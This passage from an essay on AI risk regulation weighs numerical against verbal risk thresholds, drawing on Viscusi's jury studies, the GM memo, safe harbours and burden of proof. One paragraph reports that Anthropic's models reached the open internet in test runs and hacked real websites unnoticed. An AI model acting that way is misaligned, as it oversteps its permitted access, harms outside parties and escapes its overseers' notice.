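In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the result for the sake of argument but questions Viscusi's interpretation. Viscusi attributes the result partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. MacCoun replies that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight alone can't explain why the versions produced different awards. Jurors may sincerely believe that a company deserves more blame if it knowingly trades lives for money. If so, explaining the arithmetic better might not change their minds, although the 76% in the sequel suggests that it can help a little.

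Viscusi's later paper, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did, so the danger may be smaller where judges or officials decide. But his experiments compared companies that had done an analysis with companies that had not, and every analysis put a price on life. They didn't test the main question for AI, which is whether jurors would be kinder to a company that weighed lives against benefits in words, as Anthropic openly does when it says that its benefits justify its risks.

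Viscusi thinks the verdicts taught carmakers to stop analysing risk. He notes that a 315-page investigation of a faulty GM ignition switch, which caused at least 13 deaths, doesn't mention any safety studies of the switch, and that GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits his theory, but a company might neglect safety for many other reasons. AI developers may plausibly avoid numbers because they fear juries, and also because they don't know what the numbers are. Fear of juries can't be the full explanation, because companies also take legal risks when they describe dangers in words. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to be more likely to find misuse foreseeable when developers have acknowledged that people could misuse their models.

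Viscusi's remedy is a safe harbour. A company that followed the government's methods and used the government's value for a life could cite the analysis in its defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it. A similar law might encourage AI developers to publish honest estimates, but it would also hide some dishonest ones from juries. Viscusi thinks the GM memo valued lives at about a thirty-fifth of what it should have, and that a proper figure would have put the benefit of moving the tank at $77 per car, far above the cost. If the safe harbour had covered that memo, the plaintiffs could not have used it. Protecting only analyses that an independent expert had checked before the product went on sale would reduce this danger.

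### Who estimates, and who has to prove it

Independent estimators make both forms harder to evade, but only if the developer doesn't choose them. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the estimators itself. Anthropic has taken a partial step in this direction: since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has had the power to request external review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust didn't request a review of the August report and thinks it should next time.

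An estimator also needs access to more than the developer's own findings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An outsider who had seen only Anthropic's findings at the time would have missed this too.

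Developers have less room to bias their risk estimates if the method is fixed in advance. A regulator could specify the scenarios, the sources for each quantity and the figure to report before a developer trains its model, much as the Dutch government prescribed the calculation for chemical plants. Regulators could similarly fix the text of verbal thresholds. A law could let a company rewrite a threshold at any time but still apply the old wording to models it has already trained. If the company thinks the old wording is mistaken, it could ask the regulator for an exception and publish its reasons. It should also report how its latest model does under both versions, which would have answered the main question about Anthropic's weapons threshold.

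The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a model's yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. A government that has to prove the model exceeds the limit will fail, and so will a developer that has to prove the model meets it. The same is true of a limit written in words, such as "unreasonable risk", if experts disagree about whether the model's risk is unreasonable.

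When the burden of proof is on the government, as in Anthropic's draft bill, a developer can benefit from not investigating. When the burden is on the developer, not knowing the risk delays the release, so the developer has a reason to run more tests. The developer also has a stronger reason to understate the risk, so this arrangement works best when independent experts make the estimates. Anthropic's own policy recommends that outside bodies decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, and says that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

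### Do numbers expose a political choice or disguise it?

How much danger people should have to bear is a political question, and supporters of numbers argue that a number lets the public answer it. Voters can object to 1 in 10,000 and demand 1 in a million. The word "unreasonable" gives them much less to object to, because each voter can read it as the limit they would have chosen. The GM memo supports this argument, since jurors could attack the value the company put on a life only because someone had written it down.

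Critics reply that a number makes a political choice look like a scientific finding. The 1 in 1,000 threshold that guides American workplace regulators, for example, came from a judge's illustration. The method of estimating risk can hide further choices. If a legislature spent weeks debating a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an official then let developers report the median estimate instead of the mean, few voters would hear that the limit had become much looser.

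The critics are right about the method, but stating acceptable risk in words doesn't solve the problem. An official who calls a risk "acceptable" makes the same political choice as one who sets a number, but gives the public less to check. Long explanations don't necessarily help. Even Mowshowitz, who reads such documents closely, found Anthropic's 186-page August report hard to get through.

A better answer is for elected representatives to set the limit, decide which harms count and say how cautious the estimate must be, while technical experts estimate the risk. The experts would still make value judgements, but fewer and smaller ones. The public would also need the limit in terms it can judge. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, once considered a regulation that would cost $100 billion and save ten lives a year for forty years. He calculated that this was like asking every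 car buyer to pay an extra $48,077 for a car that was 5% safer. Likewise, a legislature that limited the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 per model per year could tell voters that, with 50 models at that limit and independent risks, it was accepting about a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe every year.
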